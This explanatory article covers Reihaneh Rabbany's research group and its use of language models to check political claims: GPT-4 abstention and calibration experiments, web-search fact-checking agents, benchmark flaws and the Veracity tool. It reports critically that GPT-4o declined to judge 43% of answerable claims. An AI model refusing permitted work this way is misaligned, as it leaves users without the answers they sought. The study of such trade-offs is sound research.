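# Reihaneh Rabbany on using language models against misinformation

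## What has Reihaneh Rabbany said about language models and misinformation?

Reihaneh Rabbany is an assistant professor in the School of Computer Science at McGill University in Montreal, and her research includes detecting misinformation online. She is also a core academic member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. According to Mila's *Reihaneh Rabbany*, she earned her doctorate at the University of Alberta and then held a postdoctoral fellowship at Carnegie Mellon University. At McGill she heads the Complex Data Lab, which combines network science, data mining and machine learning. She belongs to the Centre for the Study of Democratic Citizenship and holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a long-term research award from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research under the national AI strategy.

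Rabbany's group holds that large language models make false content cheaper to produce but can also help people check large numbers of claims. Her main collaborators on this work are Jean-François Godbout, a political scientist at the Université de Montréal, and Kellin Pelrine, a researcher at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI.

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent behind it, and disinformation is the deliberate kind. Obvia (2025), a Quebec observatory on AI and society, uses "misinformation" only for falsehoods that people share without malice, while the group's own papers switch between the two words. The broad sense suits fact-checking, because a checker can compare a claim with evidence but can seldom find out why someone posted it. Large language models, or language models for short, are AI systems such as ChatGPT that are trained on large amounts of text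 and can write, summarise and answer questions. Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a claim is true, with or without outside evidence.

### From suspicious accounts to doubtful claims

Rabbany's earlier work in this area looked for suspicious accounts rather than judging claims. *AI research detects online trolls in Canadian election* (Davidson, 2019), written for CIFAR, describes how her team searched Twitter for such accounts before the Canadian federal election of October 2019. The team listed hashtags and phrases common in talk about the election, then used the tweets and follower networks of about 400,000 users. They applied graph embedding to these data. This method turns each account's place in a network into a list of numbers, so that software can compare accounts and pick out unusual ones. A typical warning sign was a set of accounts that looked like separate people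 but had links to one another and kept posting similar content.

The early results pointed to suspicious groups in the local politics of several provinces, and to far-right groups from the United States that were heavily engaged in Canadian politics. Rabbany told Davidson that the team wanted to know how accounts "are linked to each other" and what their tweets had in common. She said one of her main motivations was to "use my research in AI for a positive societal impact".

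A method like this detects coordination, which doesn't establish that a post is false, because real people share false stories in good faith and fake accounts can post accurate news. To help readers find out whether a particular statement is true, the group needed software that could assess the statement itself.

Rabbany moved in that direction with Godbout, with whom she won a CIFAR grant in 2020 for a project called "Being politic smart in the age of misinformation". The work involved language models well before ChatGPT. In *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection*, which Mila lists among her publications, Rabbany and her co-authors found that language models of an older, smaller type could match or beat the specialised detectors of the day after some basic extra training. They also found a reason to distrust such scores. On Twitter16, a common test dataset,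 a program given only the first three digits of each tweet's ID number performed as well as the best published systems. Those digits carry information about the date, so the program could score well without using the tweets' text.

In *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, the group (Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues, 2023) tested how well GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, could detect misinformation. They open by warning that generative models had made AI-generated falsehoods more sophisticated and convincing, through deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video) and bots that run on language models. They also ask whether the same progress could "provide a path to reliable veracity evaluation".

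Their answer was a qualified yes. GPT-4 did better than earlier methods on several collections of claims, but they say "there is no path to a perfect classifier", meaning software that correctly labels every claim as true or false. They want systems that "fail gracefully" by showing users when they can rely on a prediction. Rabbany is listed last of the eight authors, a position usually held by a supervising researcher in computer science papers, and Godbout is listed second to last.

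### The federal grant and the CIFAR profile

In July 2024 Pascale St-Onge, then minister of Canadian Heritage, announced $292,675 for the Université de Montréal to build a website and a browser extension that would use language models to detect misinformation. The press release, *Helping Canadians identify misinformation online* (Government of Canada, 2024), describes a system that would cover text, audio, video and images, alert users to suspect content, and use "behavioral nudges" so that fewer of them shared it.

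Neither Rabbany nor McGill appears in the release, but other sources connect her group to the funding. A Canadian Press story, CTV News' *Ottawa funds Universite de Montreal AI project to combat misinformation online* (2024), describes the project as a partnership between Université de Montréal and McGill. Academica's *McGill, UMontréal partner on project that uses AI to combat online misinformation* adds Mila as a partner and an expected launch before October 2025. The team's later paper on its fact-checking tool also credits the Digital Citizen Contribution Program, the programme behind the grant. The release is weak evidence of what Rabbany thinks, since a ministry wrote it to explain its own spending.

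In *Reihaneh Rabbany, Mila*, a CIFAR profile of 31 January 2025, Brooks (2025) writes that language models have made it easier to find information and produce content, but have also given "malicious actors" more opportunities to make believable fakes. Brooks does not attribute these claims to Rabbany. She quotes Rabbany on why it matters what people read. Rabbany says that decisions in society are "highly influenced by the information we receive". Her example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when the information people found online affected "whether they became hesitant or willing to take measures like vaccines", with consequences for who lived and who died.

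Brooks also paraphrases Rabbany's view that online content often shapes public belief, and that this matters in politics because politicians often base decisions on public opinion. The only other quotation is about the 2020 grant, which paid for the first two years of the collaboration and "gave us the kickstart to bring the team together". The French version, CIFAR's *Reihaneh Rabbany, Mila* (2025), has the same quotations and no others.

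Rabbany's vaccine remark is a causal claim that her own research on the pandemic does not establish. In *Online Partisan Polarization of COVID-19*, she and her co-authors analysed more than 380 million posts from the social networks Twitter and Parler around the 2020 US presidential election. They measured how partisan the discussion of lockdowns, masks and vaccines was, and found that polarization peaked around events such as the Capitol riot of January 2021. The posts can't show who then declined a vaccine. Pelrine and colleagues cite outside research as evidence of harm to public health.

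Very little of the position is in Rabbany's own words. The two CIFAR articles quote her on fake accounts, the influence of information on decisions, and the value of a grant. She does not say in those quotations that language models worsen misinformation, that they can help correct it, or on what terms. The point about cost, for instance, comes from Godbout. Mila's *Disinformation 2.0 in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on a public meeting, quotes him as saying that ten US dollars now buys a high-quality deepfake. Rabbany may go further in talks and interviews elsewhere. She is a supervising author of the papers that set out the view, which counts for a good deal in computer science, but readers can't tell from this which sentences she wrote or how strongly she holds each of them.

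### The "AI Steward" and the information integrity workshop

Rabbany's authorship matters most on *Veracity* (Curtis, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the group's open-source fact-checking tool of the same name. It was presented in the demonstration track of IJCAI, a large international AI conference. The paper has eleven authors, and a note marks Rabbany, Godbout and Pelrine as equal advisers, so she was one of three people who directed the work.

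Curtis and colleagues argue that as social media platforms cut their moderation teams, individual users are left to assess claims themselves and have trouble finding credible sources. Existing tools are either proprietary, which raises problems of access, transparency and privacy, or awkward to use. The researchers propose an "AI Steward", a system that would help people check claims and filter out content that is fake or meant to manipulate them.

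They do not define "steward" beyond that, and the term covers two different services. A steward can help readers fact-check a claim and decide for themselves, or it can filter content, which makes the decision before they have seen anything. Veracity is the first kind. A user pastes in a claim and receives a score, an explanation and a list of sources. The browser extension in the 2024 grant announcement, with its automatic alerts, would have been closer to a filter.

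Curtis and colleagues write that AI can outperform human fact-checkers, citing two studies from 2024. They say researchers have paid much less attention to turning an accurate system into one that people find helpful and can trust. They also write that generative AI has increased the risk from misinformation.

The plainest statement of the two-sided view is in the call for papers for The Future of Information Integrity Research (FIIR), a workshop planned for 13 and 14 April 2026 in Dubai. The Web Conference's *Accepted Workshops* lists ten organisers, including Rabbany, Godbout, Pelrine and Veracity's two lead authors. The organisers write that AI models influence information integrity, a term from policy and security circles for the quality of people's access to knowledge, "in both positive and negative ways". They count help with finding relevant, high-quality information as positive, and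 personalised deception by AI agents and large-scale manipulation of information flows as negative. Like the papers, the call is a joint statement, not Rabbany's alone.

### A claim with four conditions

Together, these documents support the claim that language models can help people check information at scale if the models signal their uncertainty, draw on retrieved evidence, show their sources, and leave judgement to people. This list of conditions is pieced together from several documents, and some conditions have more support than others.

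Uncertainty has the clearest backing as a principle. Pelrine and colleagues make it central to their 2023 paper, and the FIIR Workshop call invites work on uncertainty and calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the claims it rates as 80% likely to be true are true. It is less clear whether the group's own tool, Veracity, meets the condition. Veracity gives each claim a reliability score from 0% (completely unreliable or false) to 100% (completely reliable or true), so a score of 50% could mean that the claim is half right or that the model is uncertain.

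The group also argues explicitly for retrieval, which means searching for outside documents and giving them to the model before it answers. In 2023 its preliminary tests suggested that web search could greatly improve performance. Brooks describes the planned app as a language model with access to the open web, and Curtis and colleagues warn that language models alone "may not be enough". But in the version of Veracity they describe, the model runs a search only if it determines that one is necessary, so the designers expect outside evidence for most claims but don't guarantee it for all.

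Curtis and colleagues present transparency as one of the tool's goals. They list its display of sources, with a credibility rating for each, among its main innovations.

The idea that people should keep the final judgement is the hardest to attribute to Rabbany. The Veracity paper includes the similar goal of "helping users critically evaluate online claims", but the direct statements come from Godbout. Mila reports that he told the public meeting the team built the system to guide users and get them "to think a little more". In *Transparent AI to verify information* (2026), an article from the Montreal AI research consortium IVADO, he explains that the team softened the tool's language because "we want to encourage people to go verify the information themselves". That article does not mention Rabbany.

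According to IVADO, Veracity avoids declaring a claim "completely false" and may instead report that it could not verify the information or that the claim is probably inaccurate. But the version in the 2025 paper also advised users on whether to share a claim, and recommended sharing only for scores above 60%. Although users could ignore this advice, it was still a kind of verdict on the claim.

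## Can a language model tell when it cannot judge a claim?

Rabbany's group expects every automated fact-checker to make mistakes, so it wants one that can recognise the claims it can't judge. In their 2023 paper, Pelrine and colleagues argue that a wrong answer can do much more harm than no answer, because a reader may accept the machine's answer instead of checking other sources. According to the author note, Pelrine led the project, while Rabbany and Godbout advised on it and contributed ideas, feedback and writing.

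The experiments are dated, since much stronger models have replaced GPT-4. They still matter because later studies reuse the group's dataset and its definition of a claim that can be judged.

### The 2023 test

The researchers compared GPT-4 with RoBERTa, a smaller and older language model that they trained on labelled claims. They did not train GPT-4 this way and only instructed it to rate a statement's truthfulness, either as 0 or 1 or on a scale from 0 to 100. Neither model could search the web in the main tests.

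Many of the tests used LIAR, a collection of nearly 13,000 short political statements with verdicts from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. Those verdicts might have been in GPT-4's training data, so the team built a new set, LIAR-New, from 1,957 claims that PolitiFact checked between late September 2021 and November 2022, after the cutoff for most of that data. Two native French speakers on the team translated every claim into French by hand.

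Three annotators then sorted the claims by whether the text gave enough context to judge them:

- Possible (927 claims): the claim is clear as it stands, as in "the earth is flat".
- Hard (581 claims): important context is missing, but a checker might work it out. "Senator X is against the $15 million cut" doesn't say which cut.
- Impossible (449 claims): nobody can recover the missing context, or the text makes no claim at all. "The senator said the earth is flat" could refer to any senator.

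The boundaries between the labels are blurred. For 342 claims, at least one annotator chose Possible and another chose Impossible, and the team had to review these claims again.

The table shows how often each model's true-or-false verdict matched PolitiFact's, followed by macro F1, which gives true and false claims equal weight. All figures are percentages.

| Claims | GPT-4, English | GPT-4, French | RoBERTa, English |
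|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 91.0 / 73.7 | 89.6 / 66.1 | 79.4 / 57.3 |
| Hard | 74.0 / 68.8 | 71.1 / 60.6 | 63.9 / 60.9 |
| Impossible | 71.0 / 58.5 | 73.9 / 53.5 | 83.6 / 71.5 |
| All | 81.2 / 68.8 | 80.5 / 61.8 | 75.8 / 64.0 |

About 85% of the claims in LIAR-New are false, so accuracy alone is misleading. A program that always answered "false" would be right more often than GPT-4, but its macro F1 would be only about 46%.

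In English, GPT-4 did worse on claims with less context, as one would expect of a model that draws on knowledge of the world. RoBERTa did best on the claims that nobody could judge. It had probably learned wording patterns associated with PolitiFact's verdicts, which wouldn't help it with other material. GPT-4's macro F1 was seven points lower in French than in English. The researchers suspect that the language changed the context GPT-4 assumed, so that it took "the president" to mean the American president in English and the French one in French.

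The results also depended on the version of GPT-4. On LIAR, the March 2023 version matched PolitiFact on 66.5% of claims and the June version on 56.0%, about the score of a program that always answered "true". Rivera, Godbout and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Confidence Elicitation and Sample-based Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Misinformation Mitigation*, found a similar fall, from 67.0% to 57.3%, when they told the model to give an explanation before scoring. The June version also gave no number for 21.6% of claims, compared with 3.0% for the March version. A fact-checking tool built on a company's model can therefore get worse when the model changes, even if the tool does not.

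### What abstention gains and what it costs

Pelrine and colleagues next let GPT-4 abstain from judging a claim by telling it to answer "0.5" if it was uncertain or the statement lacked context. It abstained on 906 claims: 306 Impossible, 352 Hard and 248 Possible. Its accuracy on the remaining 1,051 was 92.3%, compared with 81.2% when it had to answer everything, and macro F1 rose from 68.8% to 76.8%.

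When GPT-4 could abstain, it gave verdicts on only 54% of claims. It gave about 1,590 right verdicts and 370 wrong ones when it had to answer everything, and about 970 right and 80 wrong with abstention. Abstaining removed about 290 wrong verdicts and 620 right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong verdict does more than about twice as much harm as a right one does good. That seems plausible for medical advice and less obvious for political trivia. On the older LIAR set, GPT-4 declined a larger share of claims, 914 of 1,267 in the test set, to reach 82.2% accuracy. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) evaluates fact-checkers by the same trade-off between coverage and errors.

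GPT-4 declined to judge 68% of the Impossible claims and 27% of the Possible ones, so it did respond to missing context. But it still gave verdicts on about 140 Impossible claims, and 91.4% of those verdicts matched PolitiFact's. That isn't reassuring, because the text of these claims gives no proper basis for a verdict. The researchers also read a sample of GPT-4's explanations for correct verdicts on Impossible claims, from a test that didn't give it the option to abstain. Some of these verdicts were lucky guesses, and in others the model relied on general information or assumed an American setting.

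A tool could also ask the reader for the missing context. *Uncertainty Resolution in Misinformation Detection* (Orlovskiy, Thibault and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the 1,030 Hard and Impossible claims. Of these claims, 97.2% mainly lacked one of five things: the speaker, the place, the date, the subject or surrounding text, or an image or other non-textual evidence. For example, a checker needs to know who is speaking to judge "We need filibuster reform, and I've always been very clear about that". GPT-4 picked the most important missing information, asked a question about it and judged the claim again with the answer.

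When GPT-4 was free to abstain, these questions raised macro F1 from 71.8% to 85.4%. It still gave no verdict on most claims, resolving 22.7% of them, up from 16.7%. Two raters thought a user could answer 89% of the questions, compared with 51% of those that GPT-4 wrote without the categories. But a second copy of GPT-4 played the user and took its answers from PolitiFact's article. A real user who has only seen a cropped screenshot may not know the speaker or the date, so the gain in practice is probably smaller.

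### Putting a number on doubt

A score carries more information than a refusal, provided that it is calibrated. Suppose a model gives each of 50 claims a 90% chance of being true, and 40 of them (80%) turn out to be true. It gives each of another 50 claims a 60% chance, and 30 of them are true. The 60% scores are exactly right, and the 90% scores are ten points too high. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of claims in each group:

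ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |tₖ − cₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of claims in group k, N is the total number of claims, tₖ is the share of the group's claims that are true and cₖ is the group's average score. In the example, the error is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0, or 5 percentage points.

GPT-4's raw scores were not well calibrated. They leaned towards "true", so the researchers got the best match with PolitiFact on LIAR by drawing the line between false and true at 71 instead of 50. To correct the scores they used Platt scaling, which converts each raw score s into a probability p:

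p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·s + b)))

Software chooses a and b using a separate set of labelled claims, so that the probabilities fit the known verdicts as closely as possible. After this correction, the calibration error on LIAR was 5.9%, measured in ten groups of equal size.

That error is small, but a low ECE doesn't make a score useful. About 56% of the LIAR test claims count as true, so a program that gave every claim a score of 56% would have an error near zero without distinguishing true claims from false ones. The correction also depends on the mix of true and false claims. If the team fitted it to LIAR and then applied it to LIAR-New, where only 15% of claims are true, the probabilities would probably be too high. A public tool faces the same problem, because its developers can't know what claims people will paste into it. The corrected model also gave few scores near 0 or 100, even though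 some claims are clear-cut.

Rivera and colleagues looked for a better signal in the consistency of GPT-4's answers. They had it score each claim ten times, at a setting that lets answers vary, and used the scores' average distance from 50 as its confidence. Scores of 85, 90 and 95 give a distance of 40, while 20, 50 and 80 give 20. The measure has a flaw, since a model that alternated between 0 and 100 would count as fully confident. Even so, its calibration error was 13.9%, compared with 26.0% when the researchers asked GPT-4 how sure it was. Combining the two measures, with 90% of the weight on consistency, reduced the error to 7.6%.

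Rivera and colleagues present this as an improvement on the 2023 work, although the earlier paper's 5.9% after Platt scaling was lower. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, worsened from 0.291 for consistency alone to 0.334 for the mix. By the paper's formula, a model that always gave 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is better than either score. The evidence that GPT-4 could separate its good answers from its bad ones is therefore weaker than the calibration error suggests.

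Readers also judge confidence from the wording of an explanation. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, compared how assertive GPT-4's explanations sounded with how certain the model was. They measured assertiveness with another model, trained on texts that people had scored. For certainty, they asked GPT-4 for a number and corrected it with Platt scaling, so their "internal certainty" is still based on the model's own report. On LIAR, assertiveness and certainty correlated only weakly (0.3).

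The team then asked 467 people in the United States to rate how assertive four explanations each sounded. Their ratings agreed fairly well with the model's assertiveness ratings, with a correlation of between 0.55 and 0.6, but correlated only weakly with GPT-4's certainty (0.145). The second correlation is low partly because the researchers had rewritten some explanations to sound more or less assertive without changing the certainty score. The figure of 0.3 is therefore the fairer measure of the mismatch, and it is still low enough to matter for a tool that shows a score beside a written explanation. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports overconfident wording in French, German, Japanese and Mandarin too.

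The author notes of the 2023 paper and these follow-up papers all list Rabbany as an adviser who contributed ideas and feedback.

### Can the benchmarks be trusted?

All these figures assume that PolitiFact's label is the right answer for the text the model saw. Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, which Rabbany also advised and which appeared at the data-mining conference KDD in 2025. They collected 75 datasets and looked for shortcuts and for claims that nobody could judge. In one collection of tweets, nearly every post that mentioned a politician was labeled "false", so a program could score well by spotting names.

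Eight experts read 1,230 claims from 29 datasets. Each expert found that at least half of the claims could not be validly assessed without a search for evidence. The researchers then set a looser standard, under which a dataset passes if a checker with web search could assess three-quarters of its claims. Most datasets failed, including LIAR and the group's own LIAR-New.

Two annotators examined 100 LIAR-New verdicts in which a version of GPT-4 with web search disagreed with PolitiFact. They agreed that the model's reasoning was valid in 55 cases and invalid in 30. PolitiFact had rated one statement false because it accompanied a fake video, but the text never mentioned the video and would be true on its own. Among 100 verdicts that matched PolitiFact's, the annotators found invalid reasoning in only one. Standard accuracy scores therefore probably understate how well such systems reason,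 although "valid" is a loose standard, since the annotators agreed only 60% of the time before they discussed their differences. Faulty labels also distort measures of calibration, because a confident and sensible answer can be counted as wrong.

Outside researchers have raised similar doubts. In *SoK*, Xiao and Mayer (2023) surveyed 248 papers on automated detection and found that datasets and tests often failed to represent real conditions, and that evaluation was often not independent of a model's training. They concluded that fully automated methods had limited success against misinformation written by people, though this conclusion predates today's models.

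### Newer models

Newer models still have this problem. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims and let them answer "Not Enough Information". Without search, the standard models had a macro F1 of only about 0.1 to 0.3, and models built to reason step by step did little better. The task was harder than the group's true-or-false test because the models had to pick one of PolitiFact's six ratings, which run from "True" to "Pants on Fire". GPT-4 had only 28.1% accuracy on six ratings in 2023, and Rivera and colleagues suggest that the distinctions between ratings may be too subjective.

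Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, tested five models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages. GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, was the most accurate at 73.3% but declined to judge 43% of the claims. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B declined 10.4% and was 62.7% accurate. The researchers had already filtered out claims with too little context, using the Rabbany group's definition. So vague claims can't explain all of GPT-4o's refusals, and many users would get no answer to answerable questions.

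Several newer models lean towards calling claims false, whereas GPT-4's scores in 2023 leaned towards "true". Fontana, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking*, found that open models struggled to confirm true claims and did worse at this than a trained RoBERTa. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) reports the same tendency in two small commercial models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which labelled 68 to 70% of true claims false. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on true claims and on false ones, was 0.62 and 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best at 0.79. These models weren't given details of who had posted each claim, and several were tested with step-by-step reasoning off or low, so the results don't show the best that current systems can do.

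Current models vary widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tested some of the latest models on a different task, naming the author of a text. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tended to understate their confidence, and less than half a percent of their answers were both wrong and given with a stated confidence of 80% or more. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated an average confidence of 43% but was right 5% of the time.

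Specialist questions are a harder test. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) tested five recent Chinese models on biomedical questions without search. The researchers measured how often a right answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. On the specialist-level questions, scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.61. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored lowest, so it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. Neither study tested political claims, so both are indirect evidence about a tool like Veracity.

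Some signals are better than the confidence a model states. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) combines the probabilities a model assigns to its answers with the consistency of its reasoning. On three fact-checking datasets, this gave a lower calibration error than stated confidence, in line with what Rivera and colleagues had found for GPT-4. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) also improved calibration by using the probabilities a model gives to different statements. But in languages with little training data, every method they tried was poor at telling true statements from false ones, which they note makes good calibration less valuable there.

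A fact-checker can also abstain without measuring the model's confidence. *CLAIMGATE* (2026) describes a system for spoken legal and clinical claims that, like the Rabbany group's work, treats a wrong verdict as worse than no verdict. It compares each claim with a fixed collection of authoritative sources and can answer "not covered", so whether it abstains depends mainly on what the sources contain.

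## What do web search and visible sources add?

Dorsaf Sallami, who wrote her doctorate on fake news detection at the Université de Montréal, objects that such systems don't check facts. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *AI tools designed to combat misinformation may actually promote it*, she says that when AI flags content as false, "it doesn't fact-check as a journalist would" but calculates probabilities from its training data. Sallami is now a researcher at McGill and Mila and has co-written a study with Rabbany.

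*Too Focused on Accuracy to Notice the Fallout* (Aïmeur, Brassard and Sallami, 2025) makes the argument at greater length. A model produces the most probable answer given its training text, which can be coherent but wrong. It reproduces the gaps and biases of that text, and its knowledge goes out of date while people who spread falsehoods change their methods. Developers also have to train it on disputed labels, because experts disagree about whether a news story is misleading.

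The group uses retrieval to address many of these problems. If a model reads current documents before it judges a claim, its verdict no longer depends only on its training, and readers can look at the same documents. According to Gavi's *AI shows promise in the fight against fake news* (2026), Sallami has taken the same approach in her own work, building a browser extension that lets a language model search the web before it answers. However, search doesn't resolve disputed labels, and the model still writes the verdict.

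### GPT-4 with the article in hand

Pelrine and colleagues first measured how much evidence could help if GPT-4 didn't have to find it. They gave GPT-4 each LIAR-New claim together with the PolitiFact article behind it. With the full article, GPT-4 reached a macro F1 of 98.6%, but this mostly reflects reading comprehension, since the article includes PolitiFact's verdict. When the researchers deleted the verdict, the F1 was 90.7%. Without any article, it was 60.5% when they asked for a score out of 100 and 68.8% when they asked for a 0 or a 1.

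The comparison overstates the benefit of retrieval, because the two high figures come from the GPT-4 that OpenAI offered in August 2023 and the two low ones from the March version. The March version reached only 78.7% when given the article with the verdict deleted. The article therefore added 10 to 18 points for that version, depending on the baseline, rather than the 22 to 30 that the headline figures suggest.

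Even without its verdict, a PolitiFact article contains the context, evidence and reasoning a journalist has put together. A search on a new rumour will rarely find anything like it, so the researchers call the conditions unrealistic. They also point out that 90.7% isn't an upper limit, since they used a simple prompt and a single piece of evidence.

### When the system has to search for itself

In *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection* (2024), Tian, Yu and colleagues had the system find its own evidence. Rabbany and Godbout advised the project, and Pelrine supervised it. Veracity uses the project's design.

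The system divides the work between two models. The main model receives the claim but has no internet access. It reasons about what information it needs and writes a search query. A second model, which has web access but does not receive the claim, runs the query and returns a summary. The main model can request any number of searches before it answers 1 for true or 0 for false.

For a claim about oil prices, the main model planned to look up the prices in June 2008 and March 2022, starting with June 2008. One search service, run by the AI company Cohere, returned a price of $132.32 a barrel for Brent crude. The other used GPT-3.5 to summarise the top ten DuckDuckGo results, and it also mentioned a CNN report that oil had closed above $140 on 27 June. Both figures can be right, because prices change daily and differ between types of crude, but the main model has to infer this from a short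 summary.

The table gives macro F1 in percent, averaged over five runs on 588 LIAR-New claims. The researchers tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on only 100 claims to save money.

| Main model | No search | Cohere search | DuckDuckGo search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 58.4 | 57.5 | not tested |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 52.9 | 58.6 | 56.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 59.3 | 64.7 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 47.8 | 68.3 | not tested |
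| GPT-4 (January 2024) | 58.9 | 71.7 | 70.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 64.1 | 71.3 | 67.1 |

The gain of up to 20 points reported in the paper's abstract comes from the 100-claim test, where the margin of error with search was 14.5 points either way. The 12.8-point gain for the later GPT-4 has better support. Cohere's model scored 63.9% when it received the claim directly and worked on its own, so the pairing did better than either model alone.

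Search did more than give the models newer information. The later GPT-4 had training data up to December 2023, after every claim in the dataset, yet it gained more from search than GPT-3.5, whose training data ended before the earliest claim. Tian and colleagues didn't expect this. They suspect that models can't recall everything they were trained on, and that models with better reasoning benefit more from search. In a preliminary comparison, an earlier GPT-4 also wrote more concise queries than GPT-3.5 and got more relevant results.

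Some of the gain came from finding PolitiFact's published verdicts, which supplied the labels for LIAR-New. The system used PolitiFact more than any other site, nearly as often as the rest of the top ten combined. When the researchers blocked it, the later GPT-4 fell from 70.3% to 66.9% with DuckDuckGo, compared with 58.9% without search, so about eight of the eleven points gained from search remained. This is the group's best evidence that search helps when no fact-check is available, but the margins of error overlap, and other sites may have repeated PolitiFact's findings. The claims were also more than a year old by then, so evidence about them had had time to accumulate online.

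Search helped with claims that were missing context, especially when the missing piece was written evidence rather than a photo, video or recording. It made no difference on claims that were clear as they stood, and it made some models sharply worse when the missing piece was the speaker or the place. Tian and colleagues think that a model without search assumes an American setting, which is usually right in this dataset, and that search can lead it to the wrong country.

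On FEVER-v2, a set of deliberately difficult claims built from Wikipedia, GPT-4 scored about 85% with or without search, and GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.9% to 71.0% with search. The models had probably learned the relevant articles in training. Wikipedia was also a poor source for political claims. GPT-3.5 scored about 50% on LIAR-New when it could search only Wikipedia, below the 59.3% it scored without search.

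Web access slightly reduced the later GPT-4's calibration error, from 9.0 to 6.5 percentage points. But the team could not get a useful estimate of whether a particular search had found good evidence, so a system like this can miss the decisive document and have no reliable way to warn the reader.

Chatbots that search the web have had similar trouble. Gavi cites a preliminary study in which an early 2025 version of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, agreed with human fact-checkers about 55% of the time. Fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64% of the time, so perfect agreement was not a realistic standard.

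### One claim's path through Veracity

Suppose a user pastes the sentence "Oil was more expensive in June 2008 than in March 2022" into Veracity. According to the developers' guide, Veracity AI's *How the AI works*, the tool first checks that the text makes a statement. The language model then writes several search queries, perhaps one for each month's price, to get more varied results. For each website the search returns, the software extracts the main snippet of text and looks up the site's source credibility rating in a database.

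The model receives the snippets and ratings together. It is told to summarise them to say how true the claim is, and to give a reliability score from 0 to 100%. The user sees the score, the explanation, the sources with their ratings, the number of sources and their average rating. In the version that Curtis and colleagues describe, the advice on sharing also depends on this score, with a cutoff at 60% that they don't explain.

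The developers write that the score is "pulled out of the LLM directly", so no formula calculates it from the evidence. No set amount is added when five sources agree or subtracted when one has a poor rating. The model reads the ratings as part of its input, and nobody can say exactly how much weight they get.

Curtis and colleagues report no test of whether Veracity's scores are calibrated. The best threshold for GPT-4's raw scores on LIAR was well above 50, so a threshold that suits one model may not suit another. Veracity's developers say it is "less obvious" that a model will return a sensible score than that it will write a good summary. Sallami's objection still applies to the scoring, because the model produces the score even though the evidence comes from the web.

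Another weakness is that the credibility ratings apply to web domains, not individual articles, so a careful investigation and a careless opinion column on the same site get the same score. Outside researchers built the ratings by combining several existing sets, which largely agreed with one another. Tian and colleagues found that their system mostly used respectable sites, with an average rating between 0.76 and 0.80, compared with 0.87 for the *New York Times*. They found no conclusive link between the ratings and the accuracy of the verdicts.

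A good source can also mislead a system that reads it superficially. Aïmeur and colleagues give the example of a celebrity who says that turmeric cures COVID-19. A reputable newspaper may report the remark accurately, but this confirms only that the celebrity said it. A snippet might include the quotation and leave out the doctor who contradicts it two paragraphs later.

### What is left to people

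In Veracity, people make their own judgement after the model gives its verdict. Readers can open the sources and disagree with the explanation, and the tool's cautious wording is meant to encourage this. They can also rate an analysis from one to five stars, tag the part they are commenting on, such as the sources, and leave a comment. Curtis and colleagues want to use this feedback to improve the system. It needs careful handling because a user who dislikes a correct answer may give it one star.

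Journalists and professional fact-checkers can apply for access to an expert dashboard that groups the claims people submit and shows the most common trends. This could help a newsroom decide what to investigate. The experts do not approve or correct individual verdicts before users see them.

That is a much weaker form of oversight than having a person review each verdict first. Aïmeur and colleagues want people to have a larger part in making the decisions, especially in ambiguous or high-stakes cases. The Dubawa bot, a fact-checking service on WhatsApp that a Nigerian journalism organisation launched in 2024, is somewhere in between. Gavi reports that when the bot finds no relevant articles, it tells the user that there isn't enough evidence, and journalists can then investigate the claim and publish what they find. Human review of every answer would catch more errors, but it would remove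 the speed and scale that are the main reasons for using a language model. Sending people only the doubtful claims would take less of their time, but the model would have to identify those claims, and the group's own experiments show how unreliable that can be.

Visible sources help only people who look at them. In *Verify as You Go* (2026), users of Aletheia, a browser extension that also explains its verdicts, agreed most strongly that its explanations helped them understand why it had flagged a story. They also said they trusted its guidance. These answers measure what users thought of the tool, not whether anyone opened a source or caught a mistake, and trust is harmful when the verdict is wrong. Godbout doubts that the people who most need correcting will check sources, and Mila quotes him as saying that someone who firmly believes in conspiracies "will not be the one to go and verify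 their sources".

### The public tool in 2026

Veracity was open to the public by August 2026, and its code is also open, so other teams can adapt it for their own languages and elections. Canada's Senate had added it in May to the resources it offers senators and their staff. According to Charest (2026), in *Veracity, une IA transparente pour vérifier l'information*, the Senate's Office of the Law Clerk and Parliamentary Counsel chose the tool after Godbout presented it to a parliamentary study group in April. Neither Charest nor IVADO mentions whether the Senate tested Veracity's accuracy, so the adoption is better evidence of interest than of reliability.

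Godbout says that users of Claude and ChatGPT, unlike users of Veracity, don't really know which sources the chatbot consulted. That difference has shrunk, because many chatbots now search the web and link to what they find. Veracity's credibility ratings now distinguish it more than its visible sources do.

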